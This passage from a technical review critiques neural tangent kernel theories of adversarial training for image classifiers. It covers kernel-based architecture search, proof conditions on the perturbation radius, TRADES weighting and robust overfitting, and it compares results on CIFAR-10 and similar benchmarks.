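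The smallest eigenvalue and the Frobenius norm can move in opposite directions. In the two-point example, going from the clean kernel to the robust one lowers the smallest eigenvalue from 1.68 to 1.22, because the points are closer together, but raises the Frobenius norm from 2.86 to 3.04. Across architectures, the two may still rise together if some networks have larger gradients than others, since larger gradients increase every eigenvalue. The score would then mostly measure the size of the gradients at initialisation, and much less how well the kernel separates attacked inputs.

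Wu and colleagues also used several scores to choose an architecture, a more demanding test than a correlation over the whole benchmark. KNAS uses the Frobenius norm, here computed from 50 inputs attacked with PGD. EigenNAS uses the sum of the kernel matrix's diagonal entries, and NASI is another method based on the tangent kernel. NASWOT doesn't use a tangent kernel; it compares which ReLU units different inputs switch on. The searches that look up trained accuracies examined 150 architectures per run, and the table gives the average over 100 runs on CIFAR-10.

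| How the architecture was chosen | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| highest average robust accuracy in the benchmark | 79.4% | 48.2% |
| local search on PGD accuracy | 79.4% | 48.1% |
| local search on clean accuracy | 79.6% | 47.8% |
| random search on PGD accuracy | 77.1% | 47.1% |
| KNAS | 76.7% | 47.2% |
| EigenNAS | 76.6% | 47.1% |
| NASWOT | 76.6% | 47.1% |
| NASI | 66.6% | 37.9% |

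KNAS did about as well as picking the best of 150 randomly chosen architectures by their PGD accuracy, without the roughly 280 GPU hours needed to train them, so the score has some practical value. But NASWOT did just as well without a tangent kernel, while NASI uses one and did much worse. A local search that used only clean accuracy came within 0.4 percentage points of the best robust accuracy. These comparisons give little reason to think that the robust kernel in particular explains KNAS's success.

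In a different collection of architectures, networks that scored higher on a similar measure tended to be less robust. Feng and colleagues adversarially trained 223 networks from DARTS, a search space with larger cells and more kinds of operation. They tested the average entry of the clean kernel matrix at initialisation, which, like the Frobenius norm, serves as an easily computed substitute for the smallest eigenvalue. Its Kendall correlation with robust accuracy was −0.29, so, ignoring ties, the network with the higher score was less robust in about 65% of pairs.

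Feng and colleagues attribute the reversal to a conflict between clean and robust accuracy. They support this with a derivation in which the smallest eigenvalue of the robust kernel equals minus that of the clean kernel, plus other terms. One of those terms is a margin that can take a range of values, so both eigenvalues can rise together and the derivation does not establish a negative relation. A general conflict would also be hard to reconcile with the correlation of 0.985 in NAS-RobBench-201. The clean and robust kernels are different predictors, so the negative result does not directly refute Wu and colleagues' finding about robust kernels. It does show that an easily computed kernel score can be useful for one set of candidate architectures and misleading for another.

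## What the proofs require of the perturbation radius and the mixing weight

Wu and colleagues state their two error bounds, with $K_{\text{all}}$ for clean accuracy and $\widetilde K_{\text{all}}$ for robust accuracy, for every ℓ2 radius ρ up to 1 and every mixing weight β from 0 to 1. But reworking the inequalities in their proof gives a limit on ρ that is thousands of times smaller than the usual CIFAR-10 budget, which is about 0.06 for inputs of length 1. Much of this restriction comes from loose constants, but part of it comes from mixing two gradients and would remain at any width.

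### Rewriting an attack as a change of weights

Most results on wide networks describe what happens when the weights move a little and the input stays fixed. To use them for attacked inputs, Wu and colleagues turn a change of input into a change of the first layer's weights. Let x be a clean input of length 1, x′ its attacked version and $W_1$ the first weight matrix, and define

$$\widetilde W_1=W_1+W_1(x'-x)\,x^{\top}.$$

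Since $x^{\top}x=1$, multiplying by $x$ gives $\widetilde W_1x=W_1x'$. The modified layer therefore gives the same output on $x$ as the original layer gives on $x'$, so the outputs of all later layers also agree.

The added matrix has size $\|W_1(x'-x)\|$. With high probability, the initial $W_1$ stretches no vector by more than a factor of 3. If the current weights are within τ of their initial values, the factor is at most 3 + τ. For an attack of size ρ, the added matrix therefore has size at most 3ρ + τρ, and the modified weights lie within τ + 3ρ + τρ of their initial values.

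This step is correct, and the factor of 3 is conservative. When the layer is much wider than the number of input coordinates, a random matrix of this kind hardly changes the length of any input, so the true value is close to ρ.

Greater width reduces the movement due to training, but it does not further reduce the shift that the proof assigns to an attack. In the proof, each layer of the comparison network is within $R/\sqrt m$ of its initial value, a distance of 0.01 when R = 10 and the width is one million. An attack of size 0.06 counts as a shift of up to 0.18, or 18 times as much. Gao and colleagues treat a change in the input as such a shift only over the short distance between an input and the nearest point of a fine grid, whereas Wu and colleagues do so over the whole perturbation radius.

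### Where the factors (1 + β) and (2 − β) come from

The next lemma compares the true change in the network's output with the change that the mixed gradient predicts. Write the mixed gradient as

$$g=(1-\beta)\nabla_Wf(x;W)+\beta\nabla_Wf(x';W).$$

For any two sets of weights W and $\widetilde W$ within τ of initialisation, the lemma gives

$$\big|f(x;\widetilde W)-f(x;W)-\langle g,\widetilde W-W\rangle\big|\le(1+\beta)\,Q\,\tau,$$

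$$\big|f(x';\widetilde W)-f(x';W)-\langle g,\widetilde W-W\rangle\big|\le(2-\beta)\,Q\,\tau,$$

with $Q=18e^{6C}(C+h)$. Here C is the Lipschitz constant of the activation function, which is 1 for the ReLU, and h is an upper limit, of order 1, on the length of the hidden layers' outputs at initialisation.

For the clean input, a share β of the gradient comes from the attacked input, which raises the factor from 1 to 1 + β. For the attacked input, a share 1 − β comes from the clean input, so the factor is 2 − β. The two factors add up to 3 for every β, so moving weight towards one loss improves the estimate for that input and worsens it for the other.

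The derivation also explains the condition ρ ≤ 1. The estimate of how far the hidden outputs move holds for weight changes up to 3, and an attack on the initial network counts as a change of up to 3ρ.

The remaining 1 in each factor arises because Wu and colleagues bound the actual change in output and the predicted change separately and then add the two bounds. They never use the fact that the gradient predicts the change well. For the small τ they need later, the inequalities would still hold if g were zero. The lemma therefore limits how much the output can move, but it is not evidence that the network is nearly linear.

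### The limit on the radius

For clean accuracy, the proof applies the lemma with $\tau=R/\sqrt m$ and requires the error to be at most $LR/\sqrt N$, where L is the number of layers. R cancels, which leaves

$$m\ \ge\ (1+\beta)^2Q^2\,\frac{N}{L^2}.$$

With C = h = 1, Q is about 14,500. For three layers and 50,000 examples, the required width is about 1.2 × 10¹² at β = 0 and four times that at β = 1. No one could build a network that wide, but a finite width does satisfy the condition.

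The robust half of the proof is harder to satisfy. It compares the trained network under the worst attack on the trained weights with the linear formula under the worst attack on the initial weights. These two attacks may land on opposite sides of the perturbation set, up to 2ρ apart. Replacing ρ by 2ρ in the conversion above gives a total weight change of

$$s=\frac{R}{\sqrt m}+6\rho+\frac{2\rho R}{\sqrt m}.$$

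The lemma needs s ≤ 3. Solving for the width gives

$$\sqrt m\ \ge\ \frac{R(1+2\rho)}{3(1-2\rho)},$$

which is possible only if ρ < 1/2. (Wu and colleagues print m in place of √m. For ρ between 1/2 and 1 their right-hand side is negative, so every width appears to qualify.) For unit-length images this limit is harmless.

The accuracy requirement is not. It reads $(1+\beta)Qs\le LR/\sqrt N$, and as the width goes to infinity s falls only to 6ρ. The radius must therefore satisfy

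$$\rho\ \le\ \frac{1}{6(1+\beta)Q}\cdot\frac{LR}{\sqrt N}.$$

The error bound contains $LR/\sqrt N$ multiplied by a constant larger than 1, so it is useful only if $LR/\sqrt N$ is below 1. With C = h = 1, ρ must therefore be below about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ at β = 0 and 5.7 × 10⁻⁶ at β = 1. The usual radius, 0.06, is 5,000 to 10,000 times larger. An attack within this limit could change each colour value by roughly a thousandth of one step on the 0–255 scale. The published width condition does not show this limit, because the term subtracted in its denominator does not contain ρ.

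Most of the discrepancy comes from $e^{6C}$, which is about 403 for C = 1 and reflects a worst case in every layer at once. But even without that factor, the limit would be 0.005 at β = 0 and 0.002 at β = 1. Gao and colleagues' convergence theorems require only that perturbation sets with different labels don't touch.

### The condition behind the eigenvalue bound

To show that the kernel's smallest eigenvalue is positive, Wu and colleagues separately assume that ρ is at most of order 1/d. For CIFAR-10, 1/d is about 0.0003, so ρ = 0.06 meets this condition only if the unstated constant is at least about 200.

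Their derivation needs less than this. An attack of size ρ on both inputs can raise the inner product of $x_i$ and $x_j$ by at most 2ρ + ρ². Let q be the largest value of $|x_i\cdot x_j|+2\rho+\rho^2$ over all pairs of different examples. The bound is

$$\lambda_{\min}\ \ge\ 2\mu_r^2\big(1-(N-1)\,q^{\,r}\big),$$

where $\mu_r$ is the coefficient of degree r when one expands the first activation function in Hermite polynomials, a standard family for Gaussian inputs. One can choose any r, so it is enough that q < 1. At ρ = 0.06 this means that every inner product must be below 0.876 in size. If no two images are closer than 0.5 and none are nearly opposite, as with the separation assumed earlier for CIFAR-10, the condition just holds, with q ≈ 0.9986.

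The lower bound on the smallest eigenvalue can be positive but too small to be useful. With this q and 50,000 examples, r must exceed 7,700, and the ReLU's coefficients are tiny at such degrees. Even the best choice of r gives a lower bound of only about 3 × 10⁻¹¹. With that value, the simplified error bound $L/\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}}$ is more than half a million.

The derivation also covers only the robust kernel, although the theorem is stated for $\widetilde K_{\text{all}}$. The two kernels are equal at β = 0. For any other β, $\widetilde K_{\text{all}}$ includes inputs that have been attacked twice, which can be 2ρ from the originals, and the proof does not handle them.

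### A missing factor of √m

Wu and colleagues' proof follows Cao and Gu's *Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Gradient Descent for Wide and Deep Neural Networks* (2019), which treats ordinary training. Cao and Gu's network multiplies the final output by √m, but theirs does not. Wu and colleagues still divide the weight gradients by √m later in the proof and assume that the inner products converge to $K_{\text{all}}$. This convergence requires the extra factor of √m, without which the inner products go to zero.

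A two-layer version shows how much depends on this factor. If all initial weights have variance 1/m, the network without it is

$$f(x)=\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}a_j\,\sigma(w_j\cdot x),$$

where the $a_j$ and the entries of $w_j$ are standard Gaussians. This is the 1/m prefactor that Chizat and colleagues found to lie outside the kernel regime. Multiplying by √m restores the $1/\sqrt m$ prefactor.

Without the factor, outputs near initialisation shrink to zero as the network widens, so the logistic loss is about log 2 on every example. The proof multiplies this loss by 4 to bound the error rate, which gives a bound of about 2.8.

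Restoring the factor also multiplies the error in the linearisation lemma. Cao and Gu have a lemma whose error shrinks faster than the weight change does. The table compares the two lemmas when each layer moves by at most $R/\sqrt m$, ignoring constants, logarithms and the number of layers.

| | Largest predicted change in output | Bound on the linearisation error | Error relative to change |
|---|---|---|---|
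| Cao and Gu | R | $R^{4/3}m^{-1/6}$ | $(R/\sqrt m)^{1/3}$ |
| Wu and colleagues, as written | $R/\sqrt m$ | $R/\sqrt m$ | constant |
| Wu and colleagues, with √m restored | R | R | constant |

Cao and Gu's error goes to zero as the width grows, but slowly, falling by a factor of 10 when the width grows by a factor of a million. With √m restored, Wu and colleagues' condition for clean accuracy becomes $(1+\beta)Q\le L/\sqrt N$. For the numbers above, the left side is 14,500 and the right side is 0.013, so the condition fails. In the condition for robust accuracy, the 6ρ term becomes $6\rho\sqrt m$, so extra width makes the condition harder to meet.

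The clean bound at β = 0 still holds, because Cao and Gu's lemma covers it. For other values of β, one can try to replace the crude lemma with theirs, applied separately to the clean and the attacked input. Cao and Gu state their lemma for a fixed list of inputs, but the grid argument of Gao and colleagues extends this kind of estimate to every input an attacker might choose. This replacement removes the error due to curvature in the weights, but not the error due to using a gradient from the wrong input.

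### The part of the error that width cannot remove

Even if the output is exactly linear in the weights, the gap between the true output and the mixed prediction remains. Write φ(x) for the weight gradient at x, and let the weights move by Δ, with total length R. At the clean input the gap is

$$\beta\,\langle\varphi(x)-\varphi(x'),\Delta\rangle,\qquad\text{which is at most}\qquad \beta R\,\|\varphi(x)-\varphi(x')\|.$$

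At the attacked input, the limit is $(1-\beta)R\,\|\varphi(x)-\varphi(x')\|$. These limits depend on the mixing weight β, the distance R that the weights travel, and the perturbation radius ρ, which affects how much φ changes. None of these has to shrink as the network gets wider. No choice of β makes both limits zero unless the attack leaves φ unchanged.

How far φ moves depends on the activation function. For the two-layer ReLU kernel k(θ) used in the two-point example earlier, the squared distance between the gradients of two unit vectors at angle θ is 2k(0) − 2k(θ). An attack of 0.06 turns the input by about 0.06 radians, and k(0.06) ≈ 1.977, so

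$$\|\varphi(x)-\varphi(x')\|=\sqrt{4-2\times1.977}\approx0.213.$$

The feature vector φ(x) has length √2 ≈ 1.414, so an attack that moves the input by 6% of its length moves φ(x) by 15% of its length.

*On the Inductive Bias of Neural Tangent Kernels* explains this sensitivity. The paper proves that φ has no finite Lipschitz constant for this kernel. A weaker property holds. For unit vectors,

$$\|\varphi(x)-\varphi(x')\|\le\sqrt{\|x-x'\|}+2\|x-x'\|,$$

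which gives 0.36 at a distance of 0.06, compared with the actual 0.213.

The square root comes from neurons that switch on or off. The gradient with respect to a neuron's incoming weights is proportional to x while the neuron is on and zero while it is off, so it jumps when the neuron switches. The share of neurons that switch is proportional to the angle, so the squared distance is too, and the distance grows like the square root of the angle. To reduce the movement from 15% to 1.5%, the attack would have to be about 85 times smaller. If only the output weights are trained, the jumps disappear and the feature vector moves by just 6%. *On the Inductive Bias of Neural Tangent Kernels* shows that this smoother kernel, though more stable, can represent fewer functions.

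In the two-point example, where the attack was 0.2 radians and β was 0.5, the formula limits the difference to 0.27, and the actual difference was 0.08. The limit can be far larger with a large dataset, because R is larger. As a multiple of the output that the proof aims for, the limit is $\beta\times0.213\times\sqrt{y^{\top}K_{\text{all}}^{-1}y}$ in the notation of the error bounds. At β = 0.5 this is below 1 only if $y^{\top}K_{\text{all}}^{-1}y$ is below about 88. At 5,600, about the largest value for which the clean bound could be useful, the limit is eight times the intended output. The true difference is probably much smaller, since it reaches the limit only if Δ lines up with φ(x) − φ(x′), but the proof would have to show that Δ doesn't line up this way.

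Setting β = 1 removes the gap at the attacked input, but the comparison network is still fitted to attacks computed at the initial weights, and later attacks may produce different inputs. Two points 0.12 apart have feature vectors that differ by 23% of their length, and widening the network does not reduce this difference either.

### A guarantee for the mixed loss itself

These difficulties arise because Wu and colleagues bound the clean and attacked losses separately, while training follows the gradient of their mixture. If we ask only about the mixture, the regret argument of Gao and colleagues applies almost unchanged. Hold the attacked point fixed at each step. For β between 0 and 1, the mixed loss is then a weighted average of two nearly convex functions of the weights, so it is nearly convex too, and the training step uses exactly its gradient. Adding up the steps gives

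$$(1-\beta)\,\overline L_{\text{clean}}+\beta\,\overline L_{\text{attacked}}\ \le\ L_*(W^*)+\varepsilon,$$

where the bars denote averages over training and $L_*(W^*)$ is the robust loss of the best network in the initialisation ball. There is no numerical limit on ρ.

Both losses are non-negative, so with mixing weight β the attacked loss is at most $(L_*(W^*)+\varepsilon)/\beta$ and the clean loss is at most $(L_*(W^*)+\varepsilon)/(1-\beta)$. The bound on the attacked loss is twice $L_*(W^*)+\varepsilon$ for an even split and ten times for β = 0.1. If the attack never returns a point with a lower loss than the clean input, which is easy to arrange, the clean loss is also at most $L_*(W^*)+\varepsilon$ for every β.

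The drawback is that the comparison network must be correct throughout every perturbation set. Its distance from initialisation is therefore the R of the existence theorems, which is large and mostly unknown, and can no longer be calculated from $y^{\top}K_{\text{all}}^{-1}y$.

### Mixing weights in practice

Practitioners have mostly chosen the mixing weight by trial. Goodfellow and colleagues first guessed an even split, which worked well enough that they didn't try others. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) uses the same split with PGD-attacked inputs, and reports that the mixture performs better than attacked inputs alone and helps keep clean accuracy high.

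TRADES, a method that Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, introduced, replaces the attacked loss with a penalty that doesn't involve the label. Its starting point is that robust error has two parts. One is the ordinary error. The other is the boundary error, the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly but that lie within ρ of a point where its answer changes. For labels of ±1, TRADES minimises the average of

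$$\ell\big(yf(x)\big)+\max_{\|x'-x\|\le\rho}\ell\big(f(x)f(x')/\lambda\big).$$

The penalty is large when the clean and attacked outputs have opposite signs. A smaller λ puts more emphasis on robustness.

Zhang, Xing and colleagues use a simple example to show why one might want to adjust this emphasis. Inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the correct label alternates between neighbouring intervals of width ρ. The classifier that follows the labels has no ordinary error, but an attacker can fool it on every input. A classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong half the time, with or without an attack. Minimising the objective tends to give the accurate classifier when λ is very large and the constant one when λ is close to zero.

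No fixed β reproduces this objective. The weight gradient of the penalty is proportional to $f(x')\nabla_Wf(x)+f(x)\nabla_Wf(x')$. If the network starts with zero output, this gradient is zero, so the penalty doesn't affect the first step and contributes only as the outputs grow. The penalty is also not convex in the pair of outputs f(x) and f(x′), even if both are exactly linear in the weights. The regret argument therefore doesn't extend to TRADES.

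### Wider networks need a larger robustness weight

Researchers often tune the robustness weight on a small network and reuse it on a large one. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, tested this practice on CIFAR-10, using residual networks whose layers were 1, 5 or 10 times a base width. For TRADES, they multiplied the penalty by the weight, so a larger weight emphasizes robustness more. They tried weights from 6, the original recommendation, to 21.

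They also varied the weight in ordinary adversarial training. Their objective is the clean loss plus β times the difference between attacked and clean loss, and they tried values of β above 1, up to 2. The table gives accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack at 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm.

| Width | TRADES, weight 6 | TRADES, best weight | Adversarial training, β = 1 | Adversarial training, best β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
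| 1 | 47.8% | 48.0% at 9 | 48.0% | 49.2% at 1.25 |
| 5 | 54.5% | 55.6% at 12 | 50.9% | 54.4% at 1.75 |
| 10 | 54.2% | 56.4% at 18 | 50.1% | 55.8% at 2 |

Increasing the width from 5 to 10 improved robustness only when the weight was raised above its usual value. The exact optimum is less certain than this trend because robustness changes little near it. At width 10, the TRADES results for weights of 12 to 21 were all between 56.0% and 56.4%, over three runs each. The best β at width 10 was also the largest value tested, so the true optimum may be higher. On CIFAR-100, the widest network improved from 30.5% to 33.0% when the TRADES weight rose from 6 to 18, while the narrowest did slightly worse.

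To see where the loss came from, Wu, Chen and colleagues measured perturbation stability, the share of inputs on which the attack does not change the network's answer, whether right or wrong. An input counts as robust only if the answer is both correct and stable. At a TRADES weight of 6, increasing the width from 1 to 10 raised clean accuracy from 76.3% to 84.9% but lowered stability from 69.3% to 67.3%. A larger weight restored some of the stability but slightly lowered clean accuracy.

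They also developed a way to set the weight automatically. They measure the ratio of clean loss to robustness penalty in a well-tuned small network, then adjust the weight while training the large network to keep the same ratio. At width 10, this gave a weight of 16.4 and 56.5% robust accuracy, and took 50 GPU hours, compared with 192 for a manual search.

For β above 1, the clean loss has a negative weight in the objective. A convex loss with a negative weight is no longer convex, so even the guarantee for the mixed loss fails there. At every width tested, the best β lies outside the range the theory covers.

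Wu, Chen and colleagues explain the drop in stability with a lemma about networks near initialisation, based on the setting of Gao and colleagues. It bounds the gradient of the loss with respect to the input by order $\sqrt{mH}$, where H is the number of layers, and they infer that wider networks are more sensitive. But the gradient need not grow with width just because its upper bound does. In the two-layer ReLU network of Du and colleagues at initialisation, the gradient's length is about $\sqrt{d/2}$ at any width, or about 39 for CIFAR-10. The lemma also requires ρ to be at most a small constant divided by $H^6(\log m)^3$. For three layers and a width of 1,000, this limit is at most about 4 × 10⁻⁶, even if the constant is as large as 1.

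The measurements are better evidence than the lemma. The largest input gradient found during the attack was generally larger in wider networks throughout training, plausibly because wider networks fit the clean data better and give more confident outputs, which makes the output change faster between classes. This effect would come from training, not from the initial weights. In the kernel regime, by contrast, extra width eventually changes nothing, so the best β should settle at a fixed value. The experiments show no sign of this up to width 10.

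*Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (2021) considers the same weight for linear classifiers, where adding an explicit penalty finds the most robust classifier as long as the penalty's weight is small enough. On CIFAR-10, however, TRADES lost robustness as its weight was reduced. The paper suggests that a network with enough capacity, trained for long enough at the right radius, should also do better with a smaller weight. Wu, Chen and colleagues' results suggest the opposite, at least when capacity is added through width.

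## Closed-form training dynamics and robust overfitting

Gao and colleagues' convergence theorem bounds the attacked loss at the best step of training but doesn't cover what happens if training continues. In experiments, continued training often improves the network on attacked training images while making it worse on attacked test images. Fu and Wang proposed an explanation based on the tangent kernel. In their linearised network, the effect of the attack fades during long training, until the network is the same as one trained without attacks. This conclusion follows from their equations, and a short proof shows that it holds without some of their conditions. But the equations describe an attack that weakens as the network fits the data, and real networks don't end up in the state the theory predicts.

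### Robust overfitting in experiments

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, tracked the robust test error, the error rate on test images under a PGD attack, throughout adversarial training. On CIFAR-10 they lowered the learning rate after 100 and 150 epochs. The error reached its minimum of 43.2% shortly after the first cut, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, although the robust training loss kept falling. They named this combination robust overfitting and found it on every dataset they tried.

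| Dataset | Attack | Lowest robust test error | Final robust test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 39.0% | 45.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 43.2% | 51.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 28.4% | 31.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 71.9% | 78.6% |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 62.7% | 85.5% |

In ordinary training the test error usually keeps falling or levels off, so people train for as long as they can. Researchers brought this habit to adversarial training, where it distorted comparisons between methods. The published error of TRADES on CIFAR-10, 43.4%, came from a network saved early in training. When Rice and colleagues ran TRADES to the end, its error rose to 50.6%. Plain PGD training did as well as TRADES once they stopped it at its best epoch. They also tried penalties on the weights and several kinds of data augmentation, but none of these beat early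 stopping when used alone. Larger networks had lower errors both at the best epoch and at the end, but the gap between the best and final errors remained at every width.

Robust overfitting is much milder than the catastrophic overfitting of one-step training. At the end of training, the CIFAR-10 network still classified 48.6% of attacked test images correctly, down from 56.8%. Ordinarily trained networks have near-zero accuracy under the same attack. A theory of robust overfitting must therefore explain why a network loses some of its robustness but keeps most of it.

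### An attack without a fixed radius

The boundary of the perturbation set is hard to handle in continuous time, so Fu and Wang drop it. For each training example, their attack starts at the clean input and follows the gradient of the loss uphill for a fixed search time S:

$$\frac{dx}{ds}=\eta_i(t)\,\nabla_x\ell\big(f_t(x),y_i\big),\qquad x(0)=x_i .$$

The search rate $\eta_i(t)$ sets the strength of the attack on example i at training time t. The theory treats it as given in advance.

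To solve the equations for the linearised network, Fu and Wang hold two gradients fixed. The attack uses the untrained network's input gradient at the clean input. The training step uses the weight gradients at the clean inputs, though it computes the loss at the attacked inputs.

Take the squared loss and a single output, and let $r_i=f_t(x_i)-y_i$ be the error on the clean example. During the search, the error grows at a rate proportional to its own size. By the end, the attack has multiplied it by

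$$c_i(t)=e^{\eta_i(t)\,S\,\Gamma_i},\qquad \Gamma_i=\|\nabla_xf_0(x_i)\|^2 .$$

$\Gamma_i$ is the value at $(x_i,x_i)$ of a second kernel, $\Gamma(x,x')=\langle\nabla_xf_0(x),\nabla_xf_0(x')\rangle$, which Fu and Wang call the adversarial regularization kernel. Unlike the NTK, it uses gradients with respect to the input.

Let C(t) be the diagonal matrix of the factors $c_i(t)$. The vector r of clean errors then follows

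$$\dot r=-\Theta\,C(t)\,r .$$

Without an attack, C(t) is the identity matrix, and the equation is the one for ordinary training. Fu and Wang's solution is

$$f_t(x)=f_0(x)-\Theta(x,X)\,\Theta^{-1}\big(I-e^{-\Theta\,\Xi(t)}\big)\big(f_0(X)-y\big),\qquad \Xi(t)=\int_0^tC(\tau)\,d\tau .$$

This is the ordinary closed form with the matrix Ξ(t) in place of the time t. Each diagonal entry of Ξ(t) adds up how much the attack has amplified one example's error so far. The same equation for r describes training with no attack and a weighted squared loss, in which example i has weight $c_i(t)$. In this model, the attack changes how fast the network fits each example but does not add new inputs to the training.

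The closed form is less general than Fu and Wang state. They divide training into short intervals, solve the equation on each, and combine the solutions by adding the exponents. For matrices, $e^Ae^B=e^{A+B}$ is guaranteed only if A and B commute. Here that requires the factors $c_i(t)$ to keep the same ratios to one another throughout training, as they do if the search rates are constant. If the ratios change, the differential equation for r still holds, but the printed formula generally does not solve it.

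### Why the attack leaves no trace in the end

Fu and Wang reason that Ξ(t) grows without limit, so $e^{-\Theta\,\Xi(t)}$ tends to zero and the formula approaches the end point of ordinary training. They call this AT degeneration, where AT stands for adversarial training. Their argument uses the closed form and assumes small perturbations, but one can do without both by working from the differential equation. Let $V=r^{\top}\Theta^{-1}r$, and let $\lambda_{\min}$ be the smallest eigenvalue of Θ, which must be positive. Then

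$$\dot V=-2\,r^{\top}C(t)\,r\ \le\ -2\|r\|^2\ \le\ -2\lambda_{\min}V .$$

The first inequality holds because an attack never shrinks the error, so every $c_i(t)$ is at least 1. V therefore decays exponentially, and all the clean errors go to zero for any choice of search rates.

The end point follows from the clean weight gradients. Since the weights move only along the N gradients at the clean inputs, the outputs on the training set determine the output everywhere:

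$$f_t(x)=f_0(x)+\Theta(x,X)\,\Theta^{-1}\big(f_t(X)-f_0(X)\big).$$

Two networks that start from the same weights and fit the clean labels exactly therefore compute the same function, whether or not training included an attack.

Fu and Wang suspected that large perturbations might be an exception, because a matrix in their argument could become singular if the attack amplified some examples far more than others. The inequality for V rules this out, so stronger attacks on some examples do not stop the network from fitting the others.

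With a single training example, the attack does nothing except speed up training. Write k for $\Theta(x_1,x_1)$ and ξ(t) for the only entry of Ξ(t). The closed form becomes

$$f_t(x)=f_0(x)-\frac{\Theta(x,x_1)}{k}\big(1-e^{-k\,\xi(t)}\big)\big(f_0(x_1)-y_1\big).$$

If the attack always doubles the error, then ξ(t) = 2t, so adversarial training for time t gives the same output at every input as ordinary training for time 2t.

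Adversarial training can differ temporarily from ordinary training even with only two training points. The two perpendicular points from the earlier example have labels +1 and −1, kernel entries of 2 on the diagonal and 0.318 off it, and initial outputs of zero. In ordinary training, the two errors stay equal in size, and both are 0.43 at t = 0.5. If an attack doubles the error on the first point only, the errors at t = 0.5 are 0.18 and 0.45, a combination that ordinary training never produces. By t = 3 both are below 0.005, so the difference has almost disappeared.

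### Equal search rates only speed up training

Even with many examples, adversarial training is equivalent to faster ordinary training whenever the attack amplifies every error by the same factor. Ξ(t) is then a scalar multiple of the identity matrix, and the adversarially trained network at time t is exactly the network that ordinary training produces at a later time.

In Fu and Wang's infinite-width limit, this condition is easy to meet. They compute Γ layer by layer. It starts at $\sigma_W^2$, the variance of the initial weights, and each further layer multiplies it by

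$$\sigma_W^2\;\mathbb E\big[\phi'(z)^2\big],$$

where φ′ is the slope of the activation function and z is a Gaussian variable whose variance depends on the input only through its length. Inputs of equal length therefore have equal $\Gamma_i$, and a common search rate gives them equal factors.

For the ReLU, the lengths don't matter either. Its slope is 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, so the average of φ′(z)² is 1/2 for any variance. Fu and Wang used ReLU networks in all their experiments. According to their theory, if adversarial training of such a network uses one search rate for all images, ordinary training also passes through every function it produces. Stopping ordinary training at the right moment would therefore give the same gain in robustness. Only search rates that differ between images could improve on this, and the theory provides no method for choosing them.

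### What restoring the radius would change

Replacing the radius with a search rate also changes how the attack behaves late in training. Integrating the search equation shows that the attack moves example i by a distance of

$$\frac{|r_i|\,\big(c_i(t)-1\big)}{\sqrt{\Gamma_i}} .$$

At a fixed search rate, the distance the attack moves an input is proportional to the error. When the error has fallen from 1 to 0.01, the attack moves the input only a hundredth as far, and it doesn't move an example that the network fits exactly. PGD's perturbations don't shrink in this way, because PGD starts from a random point and its steps stay the same size however small the loss is.

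We can restore a fixed ℓ2 radius ρ in the linearised model by choosing the search rate so that the distance always equals ρ. The attacked error is then $|r_i|+\rho\sqrt{\Gamma_i}$. The search rate must grow without bound as the error approaches zero, and with one training example it diverges in finite time. Fu and Wang's theorem requires the search rates to be continuous at all times, so it excludes this case.

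Even with a fixed radius, the model would end up fitting the clean labels as before. Its loss on example i is now

$$\tfrac12\big(|r_i|+\rho\sqrt{\Gamma_i}\big)^2,$$

and the second term inside the bracket is a constant, because $\Gamma_i$ uses the input gradient before training. The loss is lowest when every clean error is zero. A real network can also lower its attacked loss by becoming less sensitive to its input, but with a frozen input gradient, the linearised model cannot.

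### Infinite dimension and infinite time

Fu and Wang justify using clean weight gradients by taking the input dimension d to infinity before the layer widths. In their scaling, an input has length about $\sqrt d$ and the attack moves it by a bounded distance, so the movement relative to the input's length shrinks like $1/\sqrt d$. The NTK depends on the inputs through averages such as x · x′/d, so in the limit it is the same for attacked and clean inputs. The attack can still change the output by an amount that does not vanish, because the input gradient has length of order 1.

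Fu and Wang remark that their theorem also covers large perturbations, but only those whose size stays bounded as the dimension grows. On CIFAR-10, the usual attack moves an image by about 6% of its length and, as calculated earlier, its feature vector under the two-layer ReLU kernel by about 15%. Shifts of that size can matter over a long training run, because each attacked image moves the weights slightly out of the N directions the theory confines them to.

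The order of the time and width limits is another gap. The theorem fixes a training time T and shows that the real and linearised networks agree up to time T as the width goes to infinity, but degeneration concerns unlimited training time. The error bound in the proof contains a double exponential in T, so it does not allow T to grow with the width at any practical rate. Fu and Wang also assume, without proof, that the slopes of the loss add up to a bounded total over the time T. They require an activation function with a bounded second derivative, which the ReLU doesn't have.

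Fu and Wang's result is compatible with Gao and colleagues' convergence theorem, although *Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* contrasts the two. The theorem covers only the attack used in training, and Fu and Wang's attack eventually leaves every training input unchanged.

### Adv-NTK

If Ξ(t) contains whatever robustness adversarial training adds, one might choose it directly instead of waiting for training to produce it. Fu and Wang's algorithm Adv-NTK does this for an infinitely wide network. It splits the training images into a large set for building the kernel model and a smaller validation set. The model is

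$$f_\varpi(x)=\Theta(x,X)\,\Theta^{-1}\big(I-e^{-\Theta\,\mathrm{Diag}(\varpi)}\big)\,y,$$

where ϖ is a list of adjustable numbers that takes the place of the diagonal of Ξ(t). All of them start at zero. At each step, the algorithm draws a batch of validation images, attacks them with PGD at the chosen radius, and moves ϖ a fixed distance in the direction that lowers the squared loss on the attacked images.

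Fu and Wang tested the method on CIFAR-10, using 10,000 images to build the model and 2,000 for validation. They compared it with ordinary kernel regression, which uses no attack in training, and with finite networks adversarially trained for 20,000 steps. The finite networks had 512 units per hidden layer, or 256 channels if convolutional. The table gives accuracy on the full test set under PGD attacks with an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255.

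| Network | Adversarial training, finite width | Plain kernel | Adv-NTK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, 3 layers | 26.93% | 2.81% | 23.45% |
| Fully connected, 5 layers | 21.05% | 4.74% | 21.90% |
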